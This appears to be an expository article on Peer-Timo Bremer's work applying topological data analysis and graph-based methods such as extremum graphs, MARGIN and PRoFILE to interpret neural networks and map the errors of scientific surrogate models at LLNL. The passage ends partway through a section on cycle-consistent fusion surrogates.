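# Peer-Timo Bremer's work on topological analysis and the interpretability of neural networks

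## Bremer's background and the topology behind the work

Peer-Timo Bremer is a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. Bremer's field is topological data analysis, the study of data through features of shape, such as peaks, connected pieces and holes, that survive stretching and bending. In the late 2010s, Bremer and colleagues at LLNL and the University of Utah began applying ideas from that field to neural networks to help people understand what a trained model does and why, a goal called interpretability. Nearly all of this work is collaborative, and the first author is often someone else.

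Bremer earned a diploma in mathematics and computer science in Hannover in 2000 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Davis, in 2004. After a postdoctoral post at the University of Illinois, Bremer joined LLNL's Center for Applied Scientific Computing in December 2006, according to *Peer-Timo Bremer*, a biography from the 2016 supercomputing conference SC16. In 2016 Bremer was a project leader at the center and also held a part-time research post at Utah. By 2020, according to a biography from SC20, the Utah post was associate director for research at the Center for Extreme Data Management, Analysis, and Visualization (CEDMAV). CEDMAV's undated staff page, *The Team*, lists the computer scientist Valerio Pascucci as director.

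Bremer and Pascucci were writing together well before that. In *Topological Hierarchy for Functions on Triangulated Surfaces*, Bremer, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2004), with Pascucci as last author, simplified a function on a two-dimensional surface by canceling its peaks, pits and passes in pairs. A user could then choose a coarse or a fine version of the function. The later work applies this canceling to data with many more dimensions.

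### Why an average error is not enough

Much of the LLNL work concerns surrogate models, here neural networks that learn to quickly reproduce the output of a slow simulation. Average error is the obvious measure of a surrogate's quality, but it can hide a large error on the case you care about. If a surrogate is off by 1% on 99 cases out of 100 and by 100% on the last one, its average error is only about 2%.

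Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models*, a paper with Bremer as last author, point out that the response of a complex physics model can change abruptly within a very small region of its inputs. A surrogate with low overall error can still be very wrong there, and these regions tend to interest scientists most. Scientists also use surrogates to design new experiments, so they need to know where the errors are small enough to rely on the surrogate. Most interpretation methods of the time didn't help much with this because they explained one prediction at a time. LIME, a well-known example, fits a simple linear model around a single case, which may explain that prediction but reveals little about how the model behaves across its whole range.

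In November 2019 Bremer helped to organize a week-long seminar on interpretability at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, with 25 participants from machine learning, visualization and applied fields. Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Meets Visualization to Make Artificial Intelligence Interpretable*, which Bremer wrote with his co-organizers Enrico Bertini, Daniela Oelke and Jayaraman Thiagarajan, lists several things users of a black-box model don't know: how it reached a decision, whether its data were sufficient and unbiased, and how it will cope with new data. The organizers considered purely theoretical checks "grossly insufficient" in practice, since nobody can turn every real-world requirement into tractable mathematics. Concerns about bias, for example, depend partly on how people perceive information.

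The participants thought visualization could help bring in expert intuition. A physicist who can explore a model's behavior can form a hypothesis, test it and form another, without first defining what would count as a fault. But a convincing picture may mislead, and the participants included the evaluation of interpretability methods among their seven research priorities.

### From sampled points to peaks

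*Visual Exploration of High Dimensional Scalar Functions* (2010), by Gerber, Bremer and colleagues, uses tests of 1,030 concrete samples to explore whether there are several distinct recipes for strong concrete. The samples contain varying amounts of cement, water, fly ash and other ingredients. If strength is treated as height, the recipes form a landscape with one horizontal direction for each ingredient, and each separate peak is a different way to make strong concrete.

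Morse theory, a branch of mathematics, describes such landscapes by their peaks, pits and saddles, the critical points where the slope is zero. From almost any other place, always walking in the steepest uphill direction leads to a peak. All the places that lead to the same peak form one region, in effect a mountain. But the theory applies to smooth functions, and the engineer has only a scatter of tested points.

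The first step is to build a neighborhood graph, a network in which each data point is linked to points close to it. The simplest version, the k-nearest-neighbor graph, links each point to its k closest points. The measurements usually need rescaling beforehand, because otherwise those with large values would dominate the distances.

The algorithm then climbs from each point, repeatedly following the steepest upward link until it reaches a peak, a point with no higher neighbor. Each point gets the label of the peak where its climb ends. Where two of the resulting regions meet, the saddle is the highest point that connects their peaks, like a mountain pass between two summits. The peaks, the saddles and the links between them make up the extremum graph. It leaves out much of what Morse theory can describe because, as Liu and colleagues note, computing the full structure is infeasible beyond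 three dimensions. The extremum graph goes back to a 2011 paper by Carlos Correa, Peter Lindstrom and Bremer.

Some of these peaks will be accidents of noise or thin sampling, and persistence is the tool for sorting them out. It is the difference in height between a peak and the saddle where it joins a higher peak. Consider five evenly spaced points in a row with the values 1, 5, 3, 9 and 2, each linked to the points beside it:

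- The 5 and the 9 have no higher neighbor, so they are the peaks.
- The 1 climbs to the 5. The 3 lies between both peaks and climbs to the 9, the steeper way up, and the 2 climbs to the 9 as well.
- The only way from one peak to the other runs through the 3, so that is the saddle.
- The lower peak stands 5 − 3 = 2 above the saddle, so its persistence is 2.

If the user decides to ignore anything with a persistence of 2 or less, the lower peak merges into the higher one and all five points belong to a single mountain. This requires little change to the data, since lowering the 5 by 1 and raising the 3 by 1 gives 1, 4, 4, 9, 2, which has only one peak. Removing a peak this way never requires changing any value by more than half the peak's persistence. Measurement errors of 1 in each value could therefore have produced the lower peak by themselves, whereas a peak with a persistence of 6 would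 remain despite such errors.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Gerber and colleagues plot the number of surviving peaks against the threshold and look for a plateau, where the count stays the same over a long range. Peaks caused by noise vanish at low thresholds, so a plateau at three peaks, for example, suggests that three are real.

To find out how much data the method needs, Gerber and colleagues tested it on artificial landscapes with two, three or four equal peaks in two to six dimensions. With two peaks, 32 samples were enough in two dimensions and 256 in six. With four peaks in six dimensions, each filling about 0.4% of the space, it took 4,096. They concluded that the share of the space a peak fills matters far more than the number of dimensions itself. Using too few neighbors makes the result unstable, and using too many can smooth away real peaks.

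### Climate and fusion simulations

The same 2010 paper applied the method to 593 runs of a global atmosphere model with 21 varied parameters. Height represented the amount of heat radiation leaving the planet. Two strong peaks appeared, differing mainly in two parameters that set the time scales of deep and shallow convection, the rising of warm, moist air. At one peak the deep convection parameter was at its minimum and the shallow convection parameter at its maximum, and at the other the reverse was true.

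Standard statistical methods had not revealed the pattern. Simple linear regression detected an effect of the shallow-convection parameter (p = 0.005) but none of the deep one (p = 0.68), and a multiple regression with automatic variable selection dropped both. This is roughly what one would expect, because when two opposite settings both produce high output, their effects largely cancel in a straight-line fit. As a possible explanation for the pattern, Gerber and colleagues suggest that clouds, which hold heat in, may need both kinds of convection working together, so an imbalance in either direction lets heat escape. The 593 runs are very few for 21 dimensions. Judging by the artificial tests, the method could find broad peaks in such data but could easily have missed narrow ones.

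A larger climate project used the same approach. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes an analysis of 35 million processor hours of simulations that varied as many as 37 parameters, in which topological methods revealed two distinct modes that seem responsible for regional cloud formation.

The fusion result is better documented. LLNL's National Ignition Facility fires 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of hydrogen to make the hydrogen fuse. Real shots are scarce, so physicists rely on ensembles, which are large sets of simulation runs with varied inputs. In the standard picture, high energy yield formed a single plateau surrounded by cliffs, and the task was to find the way up. In *ND2AV* (2015), Bremer, Maljovec and colleagues tested that picture with an interactive tool of the same name, which links topological analysis to clustering and ordinary scatter plots.

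Bremer and colleagues took 1,000 runs of a simplified one-dimensional simulation and treated yield as a function of five "drivers", such as ion temperature and capsule radius, that describe the state of the implosion. With a 10-nearest-neighbor graph, they found many peaks and no plateau in the count, so they had no sound basis for choosing the number of peaks. A more elaborate graph removed some of the noise and left two clear peaks of yield where physicists expected one. They report that the result held for other graphs and numbers of neighbors. In one of the two groups of runs, yield rose strongly with the down-scatter fraction, a measure of how well the fuel has come together, while in the other the two were almost unrelated.

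The analysis found two kinds of implosion with high yield. LLNL presents these as two very different paths, but the drivers are outputs of the simulation, not settings an engineer could choose. The 13 adjustable parameters LLNL also mentions belong to a separate ensemble in the paper, made up of 1,303 two-dimensional runs that each took more computation. In that ensemble, yield had three peaks as a function of six drivers. When Bremer and colleagues analyzed either the drivers or the duration of the fusion burn as a function of the 13 parameters, they found little structure, probably because there were too few runs. In the 1,000-run ensemble, a standard clustering method that ignored yield split the runs in much the same way as the topological analysis, so most of the pattern was already present in the combinations of drivers that the simulation produced.

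Bremer and his colleagues were surprised that topology, the most abstract option in the tool, got the most attention from the physicists. Ordinary clustering seemed like a black box with arbitrary settings to them, but they could picture "all the points that lead uphill to this peak." Familiar scatter plots colored by peak worked well, while plots whose axes were complicated mixtures of the original variables did not.

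Those mixed axes come from dimension reduction, the usual way to visualize such data, which compresses many dimensions into two. Bremer objects that "you lose information before the analysis happens", as LLNL quotes him. The Utah and Livermore tools find the peaks in the full space, then flatten the result for display. A flame simulation in the 2010 paper shows the difference. Analysis in the full space found three separate low points of temperature: pure fuel, pure oxidizer and flame that had blown out. When Gerber and colleagues projected the same data onto the two directions of greatest variation, only two of the three were visible.

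### How this differs from persistent homology

Most work on topology and neural networks uses a different kind of analysis. In their survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) name persistent homology as the most widely used tool. It usually starts from a cloud of points with no heights attached. The method links all points closer together than some distance, fills in the triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and counts the connected pieces, loops and cavities. It then increases the distance and counts again. A loop appears at one distance and fills in at a larger one, and the difference between those distances is its persistence. Applied to a classifier, the method can show that the region of inputs assigned to one class has a hole or is split in two.

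Pairing peaks with saddles is the connected-pieces part of persistent homology, with height in place of distance. If the five-point landscape were under water and the level slowly fell, the peak at 9 would surface first, a second island would appear at 5, and the two would join at 3. The second island would have lasted for 2 units, which is the persistence worked out above. Persistent homology of a point cloud describes the shape of the data, including its loops and cavities, while the extremum graph ignores these and describes a quantity that varies over the data, which can be a neural network's error as well as the yield of a fusion capsule.

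## MARGIN: explaining models by scoring the nodes of a graph

MARGIN (Model Analysis and Reasoning using Graph-based Interpretability), like the extremum graph, starts from a neighborhood graph with a number at each node. It picks out the nodes whose numbers differ most from those around them, whereas the extremum graph picks out peaks. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) argue that many interpretability tasks come down to finding such contrasts. Finding wrong labels, explaining why a network called a picture a cat, and detecting inputs that someone has tampered with normally require separate tools, but with MARGIN the user changes only the graph and the numbers.

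According to the contributions statement in the journal version, *MARGIN* (2021), Rushil Anirudh and Jayaraman Thiagarajan came up with the main ideas. Rahul Sridhar, a summer intern at LLNL, helped with two of the experiments, and Bremer helped with discussions, the overall formulation and the writing.

### From a graph to a score

The method has five steps:

1. Choose the domain, meaning the set of things to compare. These can be all the examples in a dataset or the regions of a single image.
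2. Build a neighborhood graph. The distances can come from the raw data or from the latent space of a trained network, the space of internal numerical representations that it computes for its inputs. In a latent-space graph, two images are neighbors if the network represents them similarly.
3. Define a function f that gives each node a number and encodes a hypothesis. If wrong labels tend to clash with the labels around them, f can be the share of a node's neighbors that have a different label.
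4. Filter f and score each node.
5. Turn the scores into an explanation, such as a list of examples for a person to check.

Step 4 compares f with a smoothed version of itself, Af, in which the average over a node's neighbors replaces the node's own number. The difference, f − Af, is a high-pass filter: it keeps the part of f that differs from its surroundings and removes the smooth part. The score of node i is the square of what remains:

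I(i) = (f(i) − (Af)(i))²

Anirudh and colleagues leave the choice of A open, but the neighbor average is the natural one. They also mention the plain adjacency matrix, which would sum the neighbors' values instead of averaging them, and with 20 neighbors the sum would be much larger than f. The normalized graph Laplacian, another option they list, already measures differences between neighbors, so subtracting its output from f would leave the smooth part.

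This is graph signal processing, which treats the numbers on a graph much as an audio engineer treats a recording, with sharp changes between neighboring nodes corresponding to high pitches. It isn't strictly topology, and the two approaches can identify different features as important. Suppose the values along a row of points climb by 1 at each step to a height of 9 and then descend the same way. Topologically, this is a major peak. But every point on the slopes equals the average of its two neighbors and scores 0, and the summit scores only 1, while a lone point of height 3 on flat ground scores 9.

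### A worked example

For example, five pictures of cats might all be linked to one another, with one mislabeled "dog". All four of that picture's neighbors have a different label from it, so its f is 1. Each of the other pictures has one neighbor out of four with a different label, so its f is 0.25.

| | f | Neighbor average (Af) | f − Af | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled picture | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
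| Each other picture | 0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.1875 | about 0.035 |

The mislabeled picture scores 16 times as high as the others. The filter does not change that ratio in this example, because squaring f without filtering gives 1 and 0.0625, which is also 16 to 1.

The filter starts to matter when the background varies. If 60% of a picture's neighbors disagree with its label (f = 0.6) and those neighbors have an average f of 0.1, the picture scores (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. A picture with the same f near the border between two classes, where the average might be 0.5, scores only 0.01. Some disagreement is normal at a border, so the first picture is more suspicious, and the filter ranks it higher.

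Squaring discards the sign of the difference, however, so a picture that agrees with all its neighbors also scores 0.25 if those neighbors have an average f of 0.5. Counting only positive differences would make more sense for finding wrong labels.

### The label-error study

Anirudh and colleagues tested this choice of f on 4,138 emails from the Enron spam collection, about 70% of them legitimate, and on 3,000 photos of cats and dogs in nearly equal numbers. They flipped 10% of the labels at random, ranked all the samples by score, and simulated a person who works down the list correcting errors. For the emails, they built the graph from counts of the 500 most frequent words, compressed to 100 dimensions. For the photos, they used the latent space of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Each sample had 20 neighbors, though 30 or 40 also gave stable results. They averaged the results over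 10 repetitions.

The main comparison was with influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how a model's error on one example would change if another example had been missing from the training data. It avoids retraining by comparing the directions in which the two examples push the model's parameters and correcting for the curvature of the training error. An example's self-influence is the estimated effect of its own removal on the model's error on it. Mislabeled examples tend to have high self-influence because, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, the model has to adjust its parameters to fit them with little support from the rest of the data.

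After checking 30% of the emails in MARGIN's order, the simulated checker had found nearly 95% of the flipped labels, almost 10 percentage points more than with influence functions. It found about 390 of the 414 errors in about 1,240 checks, or nearly one error in every three checks, compared with one in ten for a random order. MARGIN's lead was larger on the cats and dogs data.

The top-ranked samples tended to lie far from the border between the classes. The filter would have this effect, but so would f alone, since a flipped sample deep inside its true class disagrees with almost all of its neighbors. The study doesn't include a ranking by f alone, so its results can't separate the two effects. The email graph was built from word counts and the scores involved no neural network, so the email result shows that MARGIN can help clean data, but it doesn't explain a model.

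### Other uses

In a dataset of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service (USPS), the team looked for prototypes, which are typical examples, and criticisms, which are unusual ones. They removed each image and its neighbors from the dataset, and f measures how much adding that image back changes the dataset's statistical distribution. Low scores indicate prototypes and high scores indicate criticisms. To test the selection, the team trained a simple classifier on only the chosen images. MARGIN's prototypes performed about as well as those of an earlier method, MMD-critic, and better when neither method could use the labels. Training on MARGIN's criticisms produced a much worse classifier than training on MMD-critic's, which the team counted as a success because unusual examples should be poor training material.

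In the saliency study, the team used MARGIN to find which parts of a photo AlexNet relied on. They divided each photo into patches of various sizes, hid one patch at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence changed. These changes gave one map of the photo. MARGIN provided a second map that favored small patches, and the team multiplied the two to get the final explanation. They compared the results by eye with those of Grad-CAM, a standard method that needs access to the network's internals. In a photo of a fountain, MARGIN highlighted the fountain and the sky, while Grad-CAM gave slightly more weight to the trees behind the fountain than to the fountain itself. The team found MARGIN's version easier to interpret, but it's hard to see why the sky is a better explanation than the trees.

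The team reused the label-disagreement function on a graph built from a classifier's latent space to find images near the decision boundary between two classes. In the highest-scoring photos of tabby cats and Great Danes, the animal's face was hidden or turned away. The highest-scoring images of the digits 0 and 6 were oddly written. Both findings are plausible, but the team reports no error rate or comparison with another method.

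In another study, the team mixed 1,000 ordinary digit images with 1,000 adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Existing statistical measures separated the two groups much better after MARGIN's filtering, although the groups overlapped slightly for the stronger of two attacks. The team didn't test MARGIN against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it.

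### Blind spots and a problem in the code

The formula implies some failures that Anirudh and colleagues don't discuss. If every sample in an isolated cluster has the same wrong label, the samples all agree with one another, so f and every score in the cluster are 0. An annotator who always misreads one kind of case could cause this. Scores are also 0 inside an evenly mixed region, where every sample disagrees with half of its neighbors and so none stands out. This is a problem for the decision-boundary study, because a classifier is most likely to be confused where two classes mix evenly.

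The short Python program printed in the journal version of *MARGIN* does not match the formula. It computes the neighbor average and then divides by the number of neighbors again. It also smooths f before filtering it. With 20 neighbors, it subtracts only a twentieth of the neighbor average from the smoothed values, so it keeps mostly what a high-pass filter should remove. In the five-picture example, before the final rescaling, the mislabeled picture scores about 0.035 and the others about 0.085, so the mislabeled picture ranks last.

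A preprint revision from January 2021 contains a different program. It skips the initial smoothing but keeps the extra division, so its output is close to f itself. It ranks the five pictures correctly. If the experiments used this version, their results provide much evidence about the choice of f but little about the filter. The code the team ran may differ from the printed programs.

Another experiment might have shown what the filter contributes. MARGIN chose which papers in a citation network to label so that a graph neural network could infer the topics of the others. The team used two standard networks, Cora with 2,708 papers and Citeseer with 3,327, and took f from the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its input. The training sets ranged from one paper per topic to 140 papers in total. MARGIN's choices gave higher accuracy than the baselines,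 by 10 to 15 points according to the journal version and 15 to 20 points according to the preprint revision.

The more informative baseline drew papers at random, with weights based on their features. The journal version says these are the features "after a high pass filtering", but later says the baseline uses the attributes directly. The preprint also says the features were filtered, but then calls the baseline a version of MARGIN without the filtering. The gap between MARGIN and this baseline is some evidence that filtering helps, but only if the baseline's weights were unfiltered. Otherwise the gap must come from something else, perhaps the autoencoder, or the fact that MARGIN takes the top-ranked papers while the baseline samples at random.

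### Newer evidence on influence functions and wrong labels

Influence functions were a reasonable baseline in 2017, but their weaknesses are now better understood. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the mathematics assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which neural networks rarely reach. They trained language models with and without the examples that show a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those examples. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

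"Influence" also has several meanings. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough to accurately compute the effects of changing the training data. Ranking examples by the effect after a single training step and by the effect after full re-optimization gave almost unrelated results. A 10-point lead over one influence method may therefore not carry over to another.

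Influence methods often do well at finding randomly flipped labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of wrong labels among handwritten digits with under 1% false alarms, though the separation was much less clear on chest X-rays. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) found that self-influence was the best of four influence-based signals for random flips, but it was weaker when errors were rarer or affected only one class. None of the four reliably detected anomalous examples.

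Wrong labels are harder to find once a network has trained long enough to memorize them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared several scores at that stage, across 22 combinations of image networks and noisy datasets. They measured each score's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Self-influence averaged 0.827, while a vote among the ten nearest neighbors in the network's latent space, which is close to MARGIN's f, averaged 0.733.

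The vote fails because memorizing a wrong label moves the example's internal representation away from its true class, so its new neighbors often share the wrong label. On one set of human-labeled photos with 39.4% wrong labels, the vote flagged 45% of the examples after two passes through the training data and 9% after forty. Li, Fan and colleagues propose a method that averaged 0.949. It looks at which of the network's parameters an example affects, regardless of how strongly, and tests whether that pattern fits better under another label.

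To find wrong labels, MARGIN should therefore use a graph built from the raw data or from a network that never trained on those labels. SimiFeat, a later method that also flags labels that disagree with their neighbors, uses a separate pretrained network for this reason. However, a graph built this way reveals little about the model one wants to understand.

Random flips are also easier to find than many real mistakes. Li, Fan and colleagues gave each photo the label chosen by one random human annotator. Fewer than 90% of annotators had picked the true class for 62% of the mislabeled photos, compared with 10% of the correctly labeled ones. If ambiguous photos like these sit in mixed regions of the graph, MARGIN's filter would rank them lower. Other detectors also miss many real errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested confident learning, which compares labels with a trained model's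 predictions, on 40,000 document pages that people had reviewed. The reviewers judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful, and confident learning with default settings found less than a quarter of those.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that no detector performed best in every test. The most reliable one averages a model's predicted probabilities throughout training and compares the given label with the most probable alternative. It needs only one training run and no graph, so any new test of MARGIN should include it.

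### Feature importance when the data change

MARGIN mostly ranks examples. Thiagarajan, Anirudh, Bremer and two researchers at Arizona State University developed a separate method, PRoFILE, to rank the inputs behind a single prediction, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. They designed it to give explanations that stay accurate when new data differ from the training data. *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021.

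PRoFILE defines a feature's importance as the estimated increase in the model's error when that feature is hidden. Measuring the error directly requires the correct answer, which nobody has for new data, so PRoFILE trains a second network alongside the main one to estimate the error from the main network's internal representations. Because only the order of the features matters, one version of the second network learns to rank examples by error and ignores the error's exact size. In one example, hiding the ten most important pixels in a 64-pixel image of a digit changed the model's answer from 2 to 9.

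To test PRoFILE on shifted data, the team trained models on one set of handwritten digits and explained their predictions on another. They also used photos with added corruption and artificial data with altered correlations or variances. They hid the top-ranked features and measured how far the model's confidence fell. They report that PRoFILE identified important features more accurately than existing methods such as LIME, on both ordinary and shifted test data. The estimated error also rose steadily as the photos became more corrupted, although the second network had seen no corrupted photos in training.

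PRoFILE can't simply be added to a finished model, because the two networks train together and affect each other. Also, if two features carry the same information, hiding them one at a time changes little, so both can look unimportant even when the model depends on what they share.

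## Mapping where a scientific model goes wrong

The simulation that a surrogate model approximates can supply the correct answer for any input, so researchers can measure the surrogate's error directly at millions of points instead of estimating it as PRoFILE does. In 2019 Liu and colleagues, with Bremer as last author, built a system that treats these measurements as a landscape. Each horizontal direction is one of the surrogate's inputs, height is the size of its error, and the peaks are where the error is largest.

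The system computes an extremum graph of this landscape and uses persistence to separate substantial regions of high error from minor bumps. MARGIN's filter would instead favor isolated bad predictions. This analysis covered 8 million runs, compared with about a thousand in each of the earlier fusion analyses, and required a new algorithm and a new way to draw the results.

### Handling millions of points

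The main obstacle is the size of the neighborhood graph. In tests with five inputs, the team needed about 500 candidate neighbors per point before adding more made little difference. For 8 million points, that means 4 billion candidate links, enough to strain a desktop computer's memory.

Most of the candidate links are unnecessary, and the system prunes them with a test that Correa and Lindstrom had found to give more stable results. Two points stay linked only if no other point lies in a certain region between them. In the basic version, the Gabriel graph, this region is the ball whose diameter is the line segment between the two points. If A is at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (1, 0.5), then C lies inside the ball between A and B, so the test removes the link between them and any climb from A to B has to pass through C. The system uses a relaxed form of this test.

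It also avoids storing the whole graph by going through the data twice:

1. In the first pass, the algorithm takes each point, looks up its neighbors, prunes the links and records only the steepest way up. It then discards the other links, since the climb to a peak needs only the steepest one.
2. In the second pass, the algorithm rebuilds the links, because it needs the ones that cross between regions to find the saddles and merge the minor peaks.

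Searching for neighbors twice takes longer but uses less memory. The precomputation for 8 million points took 1.5 to 3.5 hours, depending on how many neighbors the team looked up and whether they used a graphics processor.

A scatterplot of 8 million points is slow to draw and mostly a solid blot, so the system replaces the points with counts. It simplifies the landscape to a dozen or so regions and, for each region, counts the samples in every bin of a table called a datacube. An ordinary datacube summarizes a whole dataset, but these are "topology-aware" because each region has its own. When a user raises the persistence threshold and two regions merge, the system therefore only has to add their counts.

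Each table covers at most three variables. With 32 bins per variable, one table of all five inputs would have about 34 million cells, while the ten possible tables of three inputs have about 330,000 cells in total. But the counts can't be used to answer questions that combine four or more variables.

The user works with three views of the data:

- The topological spine is a flat map of the landscape that shows the peaks, the saddles between them and contour lines around them. The size of a contour reflects the volume of the region it represents. With five inputs, a region with 32 times as many samples appears four times as large.
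- The scatterplot shows two variables at a time, with darker shading where there are more samples.
- The parallel coordinates plot has one vertical axis for each variable. Each sample would be a line that crosses every axis at the sample's value, but the system draws shaded bands based on the counts.

The views are linked, so selecting a peak on the spine shows the input values of its samples, and selecting samples in the parallel coordinates plot highlights them on the spine. The spine alone can show that there are two bad regions, but not which inputs lead to them.

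### The fusion surrogate and its four errors

The team's main test case was a surrogate built from 10 million runs of a simplified fusion simulation. Each run has five inputs and produces 12 X-ray images and 15 scalars, such as energy yield. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and four channels, so a run produces nearly 200,000 numbers.

The surrogate doesn't predict all of these directly. An autoencoder first learns to compress the images and scalars into a 20-dimensional latent space and to decode them again. A forward network then predicts the 20 latent numbers from the five inputs, and the decoder turns them into images and scalars. An inverse network works in the other direction, from the latent numbers back to the inputs. This gives four errors to map:

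- The autoencoder error is the difference between the simulation's outputs and the same outputs after compression and decoding.
- The latent error is the difference between the 20 numbers that the forward network predicts and the 20 that the encoder computes from the simulation's outputs.
- The output error is the difference between the predicted images and scalars and the simulation's.
- The self-consistency error is the difference between the original inputs and the ones that the inverse network recovers from the forward network's prediction.

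The surrogate's output error comes from both the autoencoder and the forward network. The autoencoder's error would remain even if the forward network predicted the latent numbers perfectly, and any error in those predictions changes what the decoder produces.

### What the error maps revealed

The visualization team worked with the surrogate's developers for more than five months. The maps helped them find a mistake in how they normalized the X-ray images and a problem with the batch scheduler. They then used 8 million runs kept out of training to analyze a model that looked sound by the usual measures.

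The output error had two separate peaks at different values of one input, shape mode (4,3), which controls fine details of the implosion's shape. The autoencoder error also had two peaks, separated along the same input, while the latent error had many peaks that mostly did not reappear in the output error. Liu and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder strongly influenced the output error. Judging from the images, this may be because the simulation produces more complicated patterns when shape mode (4,3) is far from zero, and these are harder to compress. Errors also tended to be high where yield was high, which is a concern because physicists are especially interested in the transition from low to high yield.

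More surprisingly, the unusual peaks in the latent error disappeared when the team trained the surrogate for 80 epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of 40. The average loss had leveled off long before the 40th epoch, even though the network was still learning in parts of the input space.

The images from those peaks had a faint cloud of fine detail around the bright center. Physicists who looked at them thought the cloud might be an artifact of the simulator or of the way it renders images. If so, the longer training partly taught the surrogate to reproduce a fault. The maps measure the surrogate's disagreement with the simulation, so they can't show where the simulation disagrees with nature. In this case, though, they did lead people to the suspect images.

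The self-consistency error depended on the amount of training data. With 100,000 training samples, plots of the error against certain inputs had a curved empty region at the bottom, which means that the surrogate was never fully consistent for some input values. The gap disappeared with 1 million samples, but the worst outliers got worse until the team also doubled the training time. The deep learning experts suspected that 100,000 samples contained too few of the more complicated images. Additional training steps could also explain why the gap disappeared, because ten times as much data means ten times as many steps at the same batch size and number of epochs.

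Even the best model had a region of high self-consistency error, at large values of the input betti_v. The physicists attributed this error to the volatile physics around the moment of implosion. But self-consistency can also fail when two different inputs produce nearly the same outputs, since the inverse network can return only one answer. A peak in this error is therefore worth investigating, but the forward prediction there may still be accurate.

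### Choosing which cell membranes to simulate

In the other application, height represented the density of samples instead of a model's error. RAS is a protein that attaches to the cell membrane and helps control growth, and mutations in it drive many aggressive cancers. Biologists suspect that the mix of lipids (fatty molecules) in the membrane beneath RAS affects its signals. Simulating individual molecules takes so much computation that a run usually covers only microseconds and a few nanometers, too little to catch rare events.

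The biologists therefore ran a coarse simulation of a larger membrane and chose small patches of it to simulate in detail. An autoencoder compressed each patch to a point in a 15-dimensional latent space. To keep common patches from using up the computing time, they used farthest-point sampling, which always picks the patch farthest from those already chosen. They wanted to know whether this worked, but t-SNE, a popular method for reducing such data to two dimensions, had given inconclusive results.

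Liu and colleagues compared all 2 million patches with two subsets of 100,000, one chosen at random and the other by farthest-point sampling. They estimated the density at each patch as 1 divided by the average distance to its 20 nearest neighbors. The full set had several well-separated density peaks, the smallest with a persistence of about 50%. The random subset had fewer and less stable peaks, with a persistence of about 30%, and perhaps only one of them was real. The farthest-point subset had even smaller peaks and covered a visibly wider range of values.

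The result for the random subset was unexpected because a random sample should resemble the full data, and the biologists had relied on that resemblance in earlier analyses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the peaks may be too small for 100,000 points to capture, or that the density estimate creates artifacts in so many dimensions. Using 20 neighbors supports the first explanation. In a subset with one patch in 20, the 20 nearest neighbors reach about as far as the 400 nearest in the full set, which would blur small peaks.

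They were also puzzled that the highest density in the farthest-point subset, about 0.82, was so close to the random subset's 0.95. They suspected, probably correctly, that the nonlinear scale of their estimate was the reason. If the patches fill all 15 dimensions, actual density grows with the 15th power of their measure, so on a common scale the two values would represent about a ninefold difference in density.

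The wider coverage is good evidence that the sampling worked as intended, but farthest-point sampling spreads out its choices by construction. The coverage doesn't show whether the unusual patches taught biologists more about RAS. The team used the method at scale in a campaign of about 120,000 detailed simulations on up to 4,000 nodes of Sierra, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer (Di Natale and Bhatia, 2019). *Machine-learning-based dynamic-importance sampling for adaptive multiscale simulations* (Bhatia, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021), again with Bremer as last author, developed the sampling further. The workflow is still in use, and *Machine Learning-driven Multiscale MD Workflows* (2025) presents a version for modest computing clusters or even laptops.

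### How strong the evidence is

Both applications are case studies by the people who built the tool and the scientists who worked with them, and neither includes a controlled comparison with other ways of finding the same problems. Simple alternatives would be to plot the inputs of the thousand worst predictions, or to fit a decision tree that predicts the error from the inputs. Liu and colleagues argue convincingly that an average could not have revealed what they found, but these alternatives don't rely on averages either. The gaps in self-consistency, for instance, showed up in ordinary scatterplots of error against one input.

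The training-time result is the most persuasive because the team changed something and the error peaks went away. Training several surrogates from different random starting points would make the result stronger, since some peaks may differ between runs.

The method also needs many correct answers. In the LLNL article *Deep Learning Surrogate Models Could Hasten New Scientific Discoveries*, Thomas (2020) reports Anirudh's estimate that a simulation can take half an hour. At that speed, 8 million test runs would take 4 million hours of computing. The maps are therefore easiest to make for fast simulations, where a surrogate saves the least time.

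LLNL released the software as *N-Dimensional Data Analysis and Visualization* (NDDAV), with a companion library for the topology called *hdtopology*. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked them in late 2024, NDDAV's code had last changed in December 2020 and hdtopology's in October 2022.

### Surrogates that agree with their inverses

Some of the same researchers also tried to build better surrogates. In *Improved Surrogates in Inertial Confinement Fusion with Manifold and Cycle Consistencies* (2019), Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, including Bremer, studied the effect of penalizing self-consistency errors during training. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2020. They trained their surrogate on 100,000 runs of the same kind of simulation, but it had four images and a 32-dimensional latent space.

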